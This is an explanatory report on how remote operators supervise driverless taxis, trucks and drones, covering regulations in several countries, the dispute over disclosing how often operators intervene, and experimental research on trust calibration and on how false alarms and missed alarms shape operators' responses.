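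Motional's staff can use some judgement of their own. At an emergency scene or in unusual road conditions, they may direct a vehicle to stop safely, or move it to a safe place, while they assess the situation. They can do this only if they know about the scene. According to Motional, the vehicle recognises such situations and sends a request.

The companies all say their vehicles can drive safely without remote help. Under *Automated road transport systems* (DGITM, 2024), from France's transport ministry, a developer must include remote intervention in its safety demonstration if the system relies on it to operate safely. A company that relied on its operators to handle a hazard could not then claim that its vehicles drive safely without them.

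### Rules for road vehicles

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers vehicles in regular service, sets deadlines for responding to calls, mainly to help police officers and firefighters. Since 1 July 2026, companies running lighter driverless vehicles have had to certify that staff answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. An officer beside the car must be able to reach someone through its voice link in the same time. Whoever answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, so a general call centre would not meet the requirement.

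Emergency officials can also send a message that closes an area to driverless vehicles. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This is a procedure in the sense used above, because it applies whether or not any vehicle has detected a fire or burst water main.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the duties of individual operators, and the deployment rules extend them to regular service. Remote drivers and remote assistants must be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there. During a police stop, they must follow the officer's commands and may not move the vehicle until the officer tells them to. Remote drivers need a DMV permit, while remote assistants need a driving licence and certification for each type of request they handle.

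A company using remote assistants must explain in its safety case (the structured argument that its system is safe) what triggers remote help and how quickly staff respond, but the requirements set no deadline for answering the vehicle itself. The company must also continuously monitor each vehicle's status and communication link. The rules call for a "system and process" for this, which software could largely provide, so they do not require a person to watch the road.

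Heavy trucks have an additional procedure for detours. If first responders redirect traffic, the remote operator must follow their directions. If the detour might have too little clearance or be too weak to support the truck, the company must have the truck park legally and must check the route before the truck continues. A remote operator is not allowed to choose an alternative route using only an ordinary mapping program, because such programs often leave out truck restrictions.

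Germany's Road Traffic Act gives the job to a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off a vehicle's automated driving and approve manoeuvres. If a driverless vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example when it is stuck behind the double-parked van, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre. The supervisor then assesses the proposal and may approve it if the vehicle has supplied enough information and the manoeuvre would not endanger anyone.

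In Germany, the supervisor must switch off the driving function without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and must contact the passengers immediately after the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition. The Act does not specify either deadline in seconds. Because signals from the vehicle trigger these duties, the supervisor does not have to watch every trip. If the radio link fails, the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

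Remote driving in Germany falls under a separate ordinance, in force since 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. The person at the remote controls has the duties of a driver and must respond to a pedestrian as soon as the pedestrian becomes a danger, without waiting for a request from the vehicle.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives a licensed company general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey with nobody in charge on board. The company therefore cannot just wait for requests if other problems would then go unnoticed. But the Act also says that a vehicle is travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. So the company has to look out for trouble, such as a stranded passenger or a stationary car, without relying on a person ready to brake to keep the vehicle safe.

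The Act leaves most of the detail, including any response times, to secondary rules and licence conditions. In June 2025 the British government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the full licensing scheme is not yet operating in December 2026.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, sets a clear signal and a time for a person in the driver's seat to take over. The car issues a "transition demand", and if the driver does not respond, it starts a manoeuvre to stop, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. The ten-second period is meant for a driver who is already in the car and can look up at the road, so it would be a poor guide to how long a remote assistant needs with an unfamiliar vehicle. UN negotiators have also drafted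 a broader regulation that covers vehicles without a driver.

### Rules for drones beyond the pilot's sight

Drone rules usually call for more active supervision than the rules for robotaxi assistants. In the United States, the FAA's Part 107 requires the pilot of a small drone to keep it in sight and give way to other aircraft. Flying beyond visual line of sight requires a waiver, and the waiver's conditions can specify how the crew will detect other aircraft. The pilot has to act when another aircraft approaches, whether or not the drone has sent a warning, but Part 107 does not set a fixed response time.

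In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation's safety, while flight coordinators would oversee flights and intervene when necessary. Coordinators would use simplified controls, such as a command to land, and would not steer the drone by hand. Their work would resemble a remote assistant's, except that they would also be responsible for overseeing the flight.

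Under the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2019/947, a drone flight beyond the pilot's sight normally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The remote pilot must avoid any risk of collision with a crewed aircraft, and must end the flight if continuing could endanger people, animals or property. The danger itself is the signal to intervene, so the pilot needs a way to detect it, such as observers on the ground or equipment that picks up other aircraft.

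European guidance also sets time limits for part of the response. In airspace where an encounter with another aircraft is unlikely but possible, the drone should begin to carry out a pilot's command within five seconds and be able to descend to a safe height in less than a minute. These limits apply to the drone and its link, and the pilot needs additional time to notice the other aircraft and choose what to do.

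### The dispute over how often operators step in

In February, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked the companies how often remote sessions took place, for example per mile or per trip, and what proportion of them led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies gave a figure.

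Waymo objected that the figures were trade secrets and would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It also argued that the raw number of requests was not relevant to how well its software performs, because the software resolves the vast majority of them before an assistant replies. May Mobility said its rate was changing too quickly for past results to be a guide, and that comparisons could mislead because companies don't measure the rate in a standard way.

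Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial confidentiality. Aurora said only that the frequency varied, and offered Markey's staff a private briefing on its operations. Tesla omitted the question from its list of answers and referred to trade secrets at the end. Motional and Zoox gave neither a rate nor a specific reason for withholding it, although Motional disclosed how its mix of requests had changed.

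The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey replied that companies which advertise the safety of their vehicles should tell the public how much human guidance they use. It argued that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. It considered Tesla's silence especially worrying because its operators can drive the cars remotely. Markey has also asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate.

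Waymo is right that the number of requests would be a poor measure of its software. A cautious system that sends a request to confirm that a road is empty would look worse than a reckless one that never sends any. But Markey also asked how often human input changed the driving plan, and that figure would exclude requests that the software resolved alone. May Mobility's objection is a good reason to agree on a standard measure before comparing companies, but a weaker reason to publish nothing.

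Markey's letter to Waymo cites an anonymous former remote operator who said in 2021 that they had to "disengage" the software and intervene around 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. The two figures may count different things, since a vehicle can receive advice without its software disengaging, but the published data are not detailed enough for outsiders to check.

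Waymo's other figures give only a loose upper limit on operator time per trip. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or at most about 106 seconds for each of the 400,000 weekly trips. If a typical request takes seconds, operators would have time for several requests on every trip, but the figures are also consistent with one request every twenty trips.

California now collects narrower data. Starting 120 days after the new rules took effect, companies testing without a driver must file a monthly report on vehicles that became immobilised. For each one, they state how long it stood before a person drove it, whether remote assistance had tried to move it, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or on railway tracks. The reports should show how often remote help fails to get a vehicle moving, but they won't show how often it succeeds within seconds.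 Companies may also ask the DMV to keep parts of their reports confidential.

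## How trust enters the decision to take over

Even a complete count of interventions would not explain why operators step in or hold back. Two operators with the same video and instructions might watch the same taxi creep towards a row of cones, and only one might stop it. They may differ in how much they trust the software or in how well they think they could deal with the cones themselves, or one may be busy with another vehicle.

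### Trust, dependence and reliability

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). It describes trust as a person's attitude that an agent, such as a colleague or a machine, will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. For example, a remote operator wants a driverless taxi to get past traffic cones without hitting anyone, but cannot be sure that it will and may have to answer for the result.

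Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to take a risk, or as the act of taking it. Lee and See instead defined trust as an attitude, using a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention may lead to behaviour. Suppose an operator has seen the software drive past fifty parked vans. They believe it handles vans well, so they trust it with the next one, decide not to intervene, and let it drive past.

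Factors other than trust can also affect whether an operator intervenes. An operator who distrusts the software may still leave the taxi alone because the controls take too long to open, or because they never noticed the van. An operator who trusts the software completely may stop the taxi because a police officer told them to.

The sequence ends with dependence, the behaviour of leaving a task to the automation. Lee and See call this "reliance", but many researchers use that word only for assuming that all is well while no alert sounds. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence and concluded that the two are related, but too weakly for one to be used as a measure of the other. A company whose operators rarely overrule its software therefore can't assume that the operators trust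 it.

Reliability is how often the automation succeeds at a given task in given conditions. Calibration is how closely the operator's trust matches that reliability. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the automation can do, and distrust when trust falls short of it.

Lee and See add that trust can be too coarse. Suppose the software gets past parked vans 99 times in 100 on dry days and 91 times in 100 in heavy rain, and that it rains half the time. An operator who always expects 95 successes in 100 is right on average, but trusts the software too much in the rain and too little on dry days. This operator's trust lacks what Lee and See call temporal specificity, because it doesn't follow moment-to-moment changes in the software's ability. Trust can also lack functional specificity, for example if an operator who has seen the software read traffic lights perfectly assumes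 that it reads hand signals equally well.

### Weighing trust against self-confidence

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied how people choose between automatic and manual control of a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could leave each of the plant's two pumps and its heater on automatic or work it by hand. They tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the automation, and automatic control when their trust was higher.

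An operator's decision to take over depends on both their trust in the software and their confidence in themselves, so trust alone doesn't predict what they will do. Someone who rates the software at 7 out of 10 would be inclined to take over if they rated themselves at 9, and to leave it alone if they rated themselves at 5. Lee and Moray also found that people adjusted their choices only gradually when the automation changed.

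Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See describe an experiment in which the automation was based on the participants' own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, yet they had more confidence in themselves. In another, drivers used a navigation aid that made mistakes. Their trust in the aid and their use of it fell further in a city they knew, where they felt more confident, than in an unfamiliar one. If remote operators behave similarly, an operator who knows the taxi's city well might overrule the software sooner than a colleague who doesn't, even if both have seen the same errors.

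Patton tested the comparison in three experiments, one on managing a warehouse and two on identifying hostile ships. People used the automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. Making the warehouse task harder didn't change how often they used the automation. In the first ship experiment, which had four levels of difficulty, their use of it differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In the second, the workload people felt also influenced whether they used it. An operator who feels overwhelmed may therefore leave more to the software without trusting it more.

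### Over-trust and under-trust as probabilities

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, turned this comparison into definitions, so that a drone simulator could detect over-trust from its users' choices. They use four probabilities, which can be given single letters:

- A is the actual chance that the automation succeeds at the task.
- T is the operator's estimate of A, and so represents trust.
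- M is the actual chance that the operator succeeds by hand.
- C is the operator's estimate of M, and so represents self-confidence.

The simplest definition compares T with A. The operator over-trusts the automation if T is higher than A, and under-trusts it if T is lower. But nobody can read T directly, and asking an operator for it every few minutes would interrupt the work. Okamura and Yamada therefore modified the definitions:

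Over-trust: T > C and M > A

Under-trust: T < C and M < A

An operator over-trusts the automation when they expect it to do better than they would but it would actually do worse, and under-trusts it when they expect it to do worse but it would actually do better. Their expectation can be inferred from their choice, since someone who leaves the task to the automation presumably expects it to do better. Identifying over-trust or under-trust also requires an estimate of how well the operator and the automation really perform.

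The two sets of definitions can disagree. In each of these invented cases, the operator has an 80 per cent chance of success and knows it, so M and C are both 0.80:

| Actual (A) | Believed (T) | Operator's choice | Better choice | Simple definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.98 | Leave it alone | Leave it alone | Over-trust | Neither |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | Leave it alone | Take over | Over-trust | Over-trust |
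| 0.90 | 0.75 | Take over | Leave it alone | Under-trust | Under-trust |

The first operator overestimates the automation by 8 percentage points, but would also have left it alone with an accurate estimate. The second operator's mistake lowers the chance of success from 80 to 70 per cent, and the third's lowers it from 90 to 80 per cent. An error in trust changes the operator's choice only if it changes whether they think the automation is more likely to succeed than they are.

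The first operator's overestimate could still do harm later. If fog reduces the automation's chance of success to 0.75, leaving it in control becomes the wrong choice, but an operator who still believes the chance is 0.98 would make that choice. An operator this confident may also look at the video less often and so miss the fog.

The modified definitions wrongly count some errors of self-confidence as errors of trust. Suppose the automation succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the operator knows this. The operator would succeed 80 per cent of the time but, after a bad week, believes the figure is 60. They therefore leave the task to the automation, and the definitions class this as over-trust even though their trust in the automation is accurate. A warning about the software would not help this operator, but evidence of their own good record might.

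It is also hard to infer trust from an operator's choices in a control room. An operator may leave a driverless taxi alone because they trust it or because another vehicle needs their attention, and the data look the same in both cases.

### When mistakes cost different amounts

Comparing chances of success treats all failures as equally bad and taking over as free. Neither is true of a driverless taxi, which may scrape a kerb or hit a pedestrian, and which may block a lane if an operator stops it needlessly. A simple cost rule can take this into account. It is an illustration, not a formula that any company is known to use. The operator should intervene when

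pL > eK + c

Here p is the chance that the vehicle fails if left alone, and L is the loss if it does. The operator makes an error after stepping in with probability e, and K is the loss from that error. The interruption itself causes a loss c, such as delay to the passenger and the traffic behind.

Suppose that a failure by either the vehicle or the operator would cause a loss of 100 units, that the operator has a 2 per cent chance of error, and that interrupting causes a loss of 1 unit. Intervening then has an expected loss of 2 + 1 = 3 units. Leaving the vehicle alone has a higher expected loss if its chance of failure is above 3 per cent, which is therefore the threshold for intervening.

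Suppose a failure would mean a loss of 100 units and taking over a loss of 3, so the operator should take over when the chance of failure is above 3 per cent. If the real chance is 5 per cent, leaving the vehicle alone has an expected loss of 5 units, and the operator should take over. An operator who trusts the software too much and puts the chance at 1 per cent will leave it alone. If the real chance is 1 per cent and a distrustful operator puts it at 5, they will take over when they shouldn't. Each mistake adds 2 units to the expected loss. Misjudging 20 per cent as 10 per cent is a larger error, but it doesn't change the decision because both figures are above the threshold.

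If the two losses are equal and interrupting causes no loss, the rule reduces to intervening when p is greater than e. This is the same comparison between trust and self-confidence, expressed as chances of failure.

The threshold can also change while trust stays the same. If poor video raises the operator's chance of error from 2 to 6 per cent, the threshold rises to 7 per cent, and the operator should no longer take over from a vehicle with a 5 per cent chance of failure. If the worst the vehicle could do is scrape a kerb, at a loss of 20 units, the threshold in the original example becomes 15 per cent. An investigator who finds that an operator did not act on a 5 per cent risk would have to know these other values before blaming over-trust.

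Operators do not do this arithmetic while a taxi approaches a row of cones, and they would struggle to tell a 1 per cent failure rate from a 5 per cent one by experience. If a manoeuvre fails 5 per cent of the time, an operator who watches it 20 times has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If it fails 1 per cent of the time, the same operator has an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Chance will therefore lead some operators to trust the vehicle too much and others to trust it too little.

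### What raises and lowers trust

*Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a review concerned with drivers inside the vehicle, describes the three layers of trust in a widely used model by Hoff and Bashir. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the weather, the manoeuvre and how confident the person feels. Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience of the particular system, and begins before first use with what the person has read or heard.

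The review criticises the model for not separating situational from learned trust clearly enough. An operator who grows wary at dusk may be reacting to what is on the screen or remembering how the software behaved on other evenings, and is probably doing both.

A person's disposition to trust matters most at the start, when they have little else to go on, but it is a poor guide to who will be careless. In one monitoring experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 19 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how the automation performs. A company that screened out high scorers might therefore turn away some of its best monitors.

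*Trust in automated vehicles* argues that the range of situations a driver has experienced matters more than the distance driven. In one road study it describes, 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. They had read about the system's limits in the manual, but tended to forget the ones they never met on the road. By the same reasoning, a remote operator who has watched a driverless taxi on one avenue for a year may have little idea how it will behave at a ferry terminal.

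People also base their trust on different kinds of evidence. Lee and See distinguish performance (what the automation does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). New operators have seen little of the automation's performance but may have had a week of training on its purpose, so their early trust can depend largely on what the company has told them.

A remote operator gets nearly all of this evidence through a screen, and the display can affect trust. In experiments on finding targets, people trusted and used automated cues more when the images were more realistic, and trusted the cues less when the images were degraded. A sharp three-dimensional picture of detected objects might therefore make the driving software seem more capable than it is. However, the experiments didn't involve supervising driverless cars, so the effect may not carry over.

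### How trust falls and recovers

Trust usually falls faster than it grows. In one of Lee and Moray's pasteurisation experiments, people completed 60 trials over three days, and a pump failed to respond properly on two of them. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. Trust recovers gradually after a temporary fault, but a lasting fault keeps lowering it until people understand the problem and learn to work around it.

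According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large, constant one. An operator can allow for a taxi that always stops a metre too far from the kerb, for example. People also continued to trust one automatic controller when another that worked independently was faulty. If a system was unreliable when people first used it, they still trusted it less after it improved.

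Distrust can also perpetuate itself. An operator who always takes over at roundabouts never sees the software handle one, and so gets no evidence that it has improved.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured these changes one decision at a time. Their 75 participants, with an average age of 23, looked at 150 pictures and then tried to pick out the one they had seen from each of 40 pairs. For each pair, they gave a first answer, received advice from an automated aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

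| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice lowered trust about three times as much as good advice raised it. By the end, average trust was 57 in the group whose aid was right 70 per cent of the time, 74 in the 80 per cent group and 82 in the 90 per cent group. People's ratings thus followed the aid's reliability even though nobody had told them how reliable it was. A person who began 10 points higher on a scale of general trust in machines also ended with about 4.5 points more trust in the aid.

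The participants also judged the aid partly by the outcome. When their first answer was right and the aid's was wrong, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the aid's answer but only 3.7 if they kept their own, even though the aid had made the same mistake. A remote operator who catches a bad path in time might likewise lose too little trust in the software because nothing was hit.

Good advice also raised trust more when the person's own first answer had been wrong. Yang and colleagues conclude that trust and self-confidence probably aren't independent, although earlier work had assumed they were. One event can change both, for example when an operator misjudges a gap that the software judges correctly. The experiment used a simple memory task and a single rating of trust, so the sizes of these changes won't carry over to vehicles. But the faster loss of trust agrees with Lee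 and Moray's result.

Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, studied people in the driver's seat of a simulator. Seventy-two volunteers took part, and the analysis covers 50 of them, aged 19 to 39. Each completed four drives of about five minutes in a Level 3 car, which at some point in each drive began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. In two of the drives, a message to brake appeared when a collision was less than five seconds away. In the other two, participants had to notice the problem without a prompt. They completed each kind of drive once in light traffic and once in heavy traffic.

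The participants trusted the car most when it warned them. On a 7-point scale, their average trust rating with a warning was 4.96 in light traffic and 4.35 in heavy traffic. Without a warning, it was 3.89 in both. According to the paper's discussion, trust was lowest when the car failed without warning in heavy traffic, but the paper's table shows the same rating for light traffic.

Trust also fell over the whole session. The share of participants who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74 per cent beforehand to 28 per cent afterwards, and the share who thought automated driving safer than manual driving fell from 58 to 24 per cent. The share who preferred to keep manual control on every occasion rose from 50 to 66 per cent, but this change was not statistically significant. Some of the decline in trust might have happened without the fault, since every participant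 experienced it and there was no comparison group whose car drove properly throughout.

Correa-Jullian and colleagues describe silent failures as particularly damaging to trust calibration. But their ratings measure how much people trusted the car, not whether that trust matched its ability. People who have just watched a car tailgate four times have good reason to trust it less. The published analysis also omits how quickly participants braked and whether they crashed, so it cannot show that lower trust made them safer.

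People's reported trust can also recover before their decisions about taking over do. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) showed 42 students videos of a Level 3 car approaching hazards such as a broken-down truck. In each of three sessions, half of the students first saw ten successes and the other half saw ten failures. Everyone then saw 20 more videos, in which the car failed once, four times or six times. Each video paused before the outcome, and the students said whether they would take over.

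Among students who had begun with ten failures, average trust was below 2 on a 7-point scale, but it rose to between 3.3 and 3.9 after the next video and settled around the fourth. Ratings from students who had begun with successes settled by about the second video. From then on, both groups gave the more accurate car higher ratings.

Their choices depended on the first ten videos instead. Students who had begun with successes were more likely to give an answer that matched what the car then did, and those who had begun with failures changed their answers more often after seeing the outcome. The car's accuracy made no significant difference to either measure. This suggests that an operator could truthfully report renewed trust after a software update and still take over out of old habit. The evidence is fairly weak, though. The car succeeded in most of the videos, so anyone in the habit of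 leaving it alone would often have matched it, and wrong answers had no consequences.

### From the driver's seat to the control room

None of these experiments tested remote operators of driverless vehicles. Their participants were drivers in a seat, viewers of driving videos, or people doing general tasks such as recognising pictures. Lee and Moray's comparison may apply fairly directly to remote driving, where the operator chooses between their own control and the software's. But operators would have to judge how well they can drive at a distance, with delayed video, rather than how well they drive their own car.

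The comparison is less clear for a remote assistant, who cannot steer. When an assistant proposes a path past a double-parked van, the software that got stuck still has to follow it. The assistant is therefore comparing the software alone with the software plus advice, and both may fail if the vehicle's sensors have missed a cyclist. An assistant can be sure of the right path and still doubt that the vehicle will follow it safely.

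Remote assistants also see an unrepresentative sample of the software's work. Suppose the software resolves 9,990 of every 10,000 difficult situations alone and requests help with the other ten. An assistant who only answers requests sees those ten and may think the software is much worse than it is. A safety driver who moves to the control room after months of smooth trips could make the opposite mistake and expect the software to handle those ten as well as it handled the rest.

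Remote assistants also get less feedback than people in the memory experiment, who learned within seconds whether they had been right. An assistant who has moved on to the next request may never find out whether the taxi passed the van smoothly or stopped again round the corner. Without that information, practice may make the assistant faster but not better calibrated.

Some respondents to the Law Commission feared that remote operators might feel detached. A detached operator may wait longer to intervene than a driver inside the vehicle would, or may intervene more readily because they won't feel the sudden stop. The simulator and video studies can't show which is more likely, because their participants, like remote operators, were not in danger.

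Railway signallers offer a closer parallel. For *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018), researchers watched experienced staff in four British signalling centres for 90-minute periods and gave them a questionnaire about trust. The signallers supervised a system that sets most train routes automatically but doesn't show which route it will choose next. They intervened by setting a route before the system could, or by blocking it from one stretch of track, and rarely switched it off. A remote operator might similarly correct one manoeuvre and let the vehicle carry on.

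Signallers behaved quite differently even when conditions at their workstations were very similar, and those who intervened more differed in some aspects of trust from those who intervened less. In laboratory studies, reliability usually matters most to trust, but among the signallers the strongest factor was how well they understood the automation. Balfe and colleagues had expected factors other than reliability to emerge, because a safety-critical signalling system already has to be highly reliable. Their observations cannot show whether signallers intervened because they didn't understand the system, or understood it better because they left it running and watched what it did.

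## How false alarms and missed alarms change operators' responses

A remote operator who looks after many vehicles often depends on an alert to know which one needs attention. The alert can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is (a miss). Operators tend to react differently to the two errors, even if both make them trust the alert less.

### Compliance and reliance

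Joachim Meyer, an industrial engineer, suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that trust in a warning may have two dimensions, compliance and reliance. Meyer developed the idea in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), using the example of a cockpit warning for carburettor ice, which can make an engine fail. A pilot who acts promptly when the warning appears is complying with it, while one who doesn't check for ice when there is no warning is relying on it.

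For someone watching a fleet of driverless taxis, compliance means opening a taxi's camera feeds as soon as its alert sounds, and reliance means leaving them closed when there is no alert.

A single trust score doesn't show this difference. Suppose two operators both rate an alert system at 4 out of 7. One responds to every alert within seconds but keeps checking taxis that haven't sent an alert, because the system once failed to report a taxi stuck on a tram line. The other never checks those taxis but finishes other work before looking at an alert, because most alerts are false. The first operator would benefit from fewer missed alarms and the second from fewer false alarms, but the company couldn't learn this from their identical scores.

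### Why most alerts can be false

Alert software typically estimates how likely it is that something is wrong and sounds an alert when the estimate passes a threshold that designers choose. With a low threshold, the alert catches nearly every real problem but also sounds for many harmless events. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but causes the alert to miss more real problems. Reducing both errors at once takes better sensors or software.

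Suppose that a fleet makes 1,000 unexpected stops and that 20 of them need a person's help. With a low threshold, the alert catches 95 per cent of those 20 and wrongly sounds in 10 per cent of the other 980. With a high threshold, it catches 70 per cent and wrongly sounds in 1 per cent:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 19 | 14 |
| False alerts | 98 | about 10 |
| Stops that need help but trigger no alert | 1 | 6 |
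| Share of alerts that are true | 16% | 58% |

For every stop caused by a problem, there are 49 harmless ones, so about five in six alerts are false even if the system catches 95 per cent of problems and wrongly flags only 10 per cent of harmless stops.

The general formula for the share of alerts that are true is

hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

Here b is the share of stops that need help, h is the share of those stops that trigger the alert, and f is the share of harmless stops that trigger it. In the low-threshold example, this gives 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.098), or 16 per cent.

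As a company's driving software improves and fewer stops need help, the formula gives a lower share of true alerts, even if the alert itself stays the same. If only 5 stops in 1,000 needed help, the share would fall to about 5 per cent. Operators might then find the alert less believable, although it would be no worse at distinguishing stops that need help from those that don't.

False alarms are also a problem in aviation. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) explain in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that designers usually set a low threshold for alerts because they assume that misses are worse than false alarms. In some air traffic control systems that predict conflicts between aircraft, well over half of the alerts may be false.

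### A simulated drone with an unreliable alert

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, studied compliance and reliance by recording where people looked. Thirty-nine student pilots each flew a simulated drone on ten legs, the first for practice. The most important of their three jobs was to fly to a series of targets and use the drone's camera to answer questions about them, such as which weapons stood on the south side of a building. On the way, they searched the camera view for small, camouflaged targets.

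Their third job was to watch gauges showing the condition of the drone's systems. Ten system failures occurred, each lasting 30 seconds. If a pilot had not reported a failure by then, the screen flashed red and an alarm sounded.

One group watched the gauges without help, and a second had an alert that sounded at every failure and at no other time. A third group's alert produced three false alarms and one miss, and a fourth group's produced three misses and one false alarm. The researchers described both imperfect alerts as 60 per cent reliable. They told the pilots which kind of error would be more common, but not how many errors to expect.

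When a failure happened during straightforward flying, all four groups detected it every time. Differences in detection appeared when the pilots were busy inspecting a target:

| | No alert | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected while busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average time to respond while busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
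| Average time to first look at the gauges while busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges in quieter periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Camouflaged targets found in quieter periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Pilots who expected false alarms were slower to comply with the alert. They took 16 seconds to first look at the gauges, not much less than pilots who had no alert at all. Pilots whose alert mostly missed failures looked about as quickly as those with a perfect alert, which made sense because the alerts they did get were usually true.

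Missed alarms made pilots rely less on the alert. Pilots with an alert that tended to miss failures spent 18.6 per cent of their looking time on the gauges, more than pilots with no alert. This left less time for the camera view, where they seemed to find fewer camouflaged targets, although that difference was not statistically significant. Despite the extra checking, they detected only 58 per cent of failures when they were busy, compared with 92 per cent for pilots with no alert.

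Compliance fell sharply even though, unlike in the taxi example, most of the alerts in the false-alarm group were true. But the pilots had been told to expect false alarms, so the experiment can't show how much of the delay came from those instructions and how much from hearing three false alarms. Training operators to be sceptical of an alert might slow their responses even before they hear a false one.

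Wickens and colleagues also compared response times with first-look times and estimated that pilots in the false-alarm group spent about seven seconds checking the gauges before they responded. This estimate is rough. The two measures can't cover exactly the same failures, because the group without an alert apparently responded sooner, on average, than it first looked.

The groups were also small. The reported statistics imply that most comparisons used seven or eight pilots from each group. Each pilot faced ten failures, only some of them while busy. The gap between the two imperfect alerts was clearer in response times than in detection rates, so 42 and 58 per cent are best read as rough estimates.

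### Whether false alarms weaken both responses

In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) judged compliance (what operators do when an alert sounds) and reliance (what they do during silence) to be "relatively independent". If the two were completely independent, false alarms would affect only compliance, and misses only reliance. In two simulated drone experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, false alarms from unreliable alerts were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks.

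The 2005 results had already given reason for doubt. Pilots whose alert was prone to false alarms spent twice as much of their time looking at the gauges as pilots with a perfect alert, even though their alert rarely missed a failure. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a 2006 technical report that became a journal article in 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley argued that the earlier experiments had too little statistical power to settle the matter. They designed a simpler test with many more alert errors.

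In this test, 32 students used a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen. They also had to press a key when the reading on a gauge below it left a permitted range. The range changed every 30 seconds, so judging the reading took some mental arithmetic. After practice, each student completed 80 trials, half of which contained a failure. One group had no alert and another had a perfect one. A third group's alert caught every failure but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

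Misses did not reduce students' compliance with the alert. When the miss-prone alert sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds on average, compared with 0.41 seconds for the perfect alert. Students with the false-alarm-prone alert took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students without any alert took to respond to a failure. Their caution slowed them down, but they still accepted about a third of the false alarms as real.

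The researchers measured reliance by how well students followed the target before any alert or failure in a trial. The false-alarm group had no reason to check the gauge then, because its alert never missed a failure. But its average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 in the miss group and less than 135 in each of the other two. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms had harmed both compliance and reliance, while misses had harmed only reliance.

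They suggested that false alarms, which are easier to notice than misses, may make people see the whole system as error-prone, and that frequent alerts are distracting. Students might also have been reading the gauge in advance so that they could judge the next alert more quickly. This last explanation seems plausible because the alert sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so anyone in that group could expect to need the gauge within seconds. Dixon and colleagues pointed out that these students actually made slower decisions, but checking the gauge to prepare for an alert would still be different from checking it because they doubted that no alert meant no problem.

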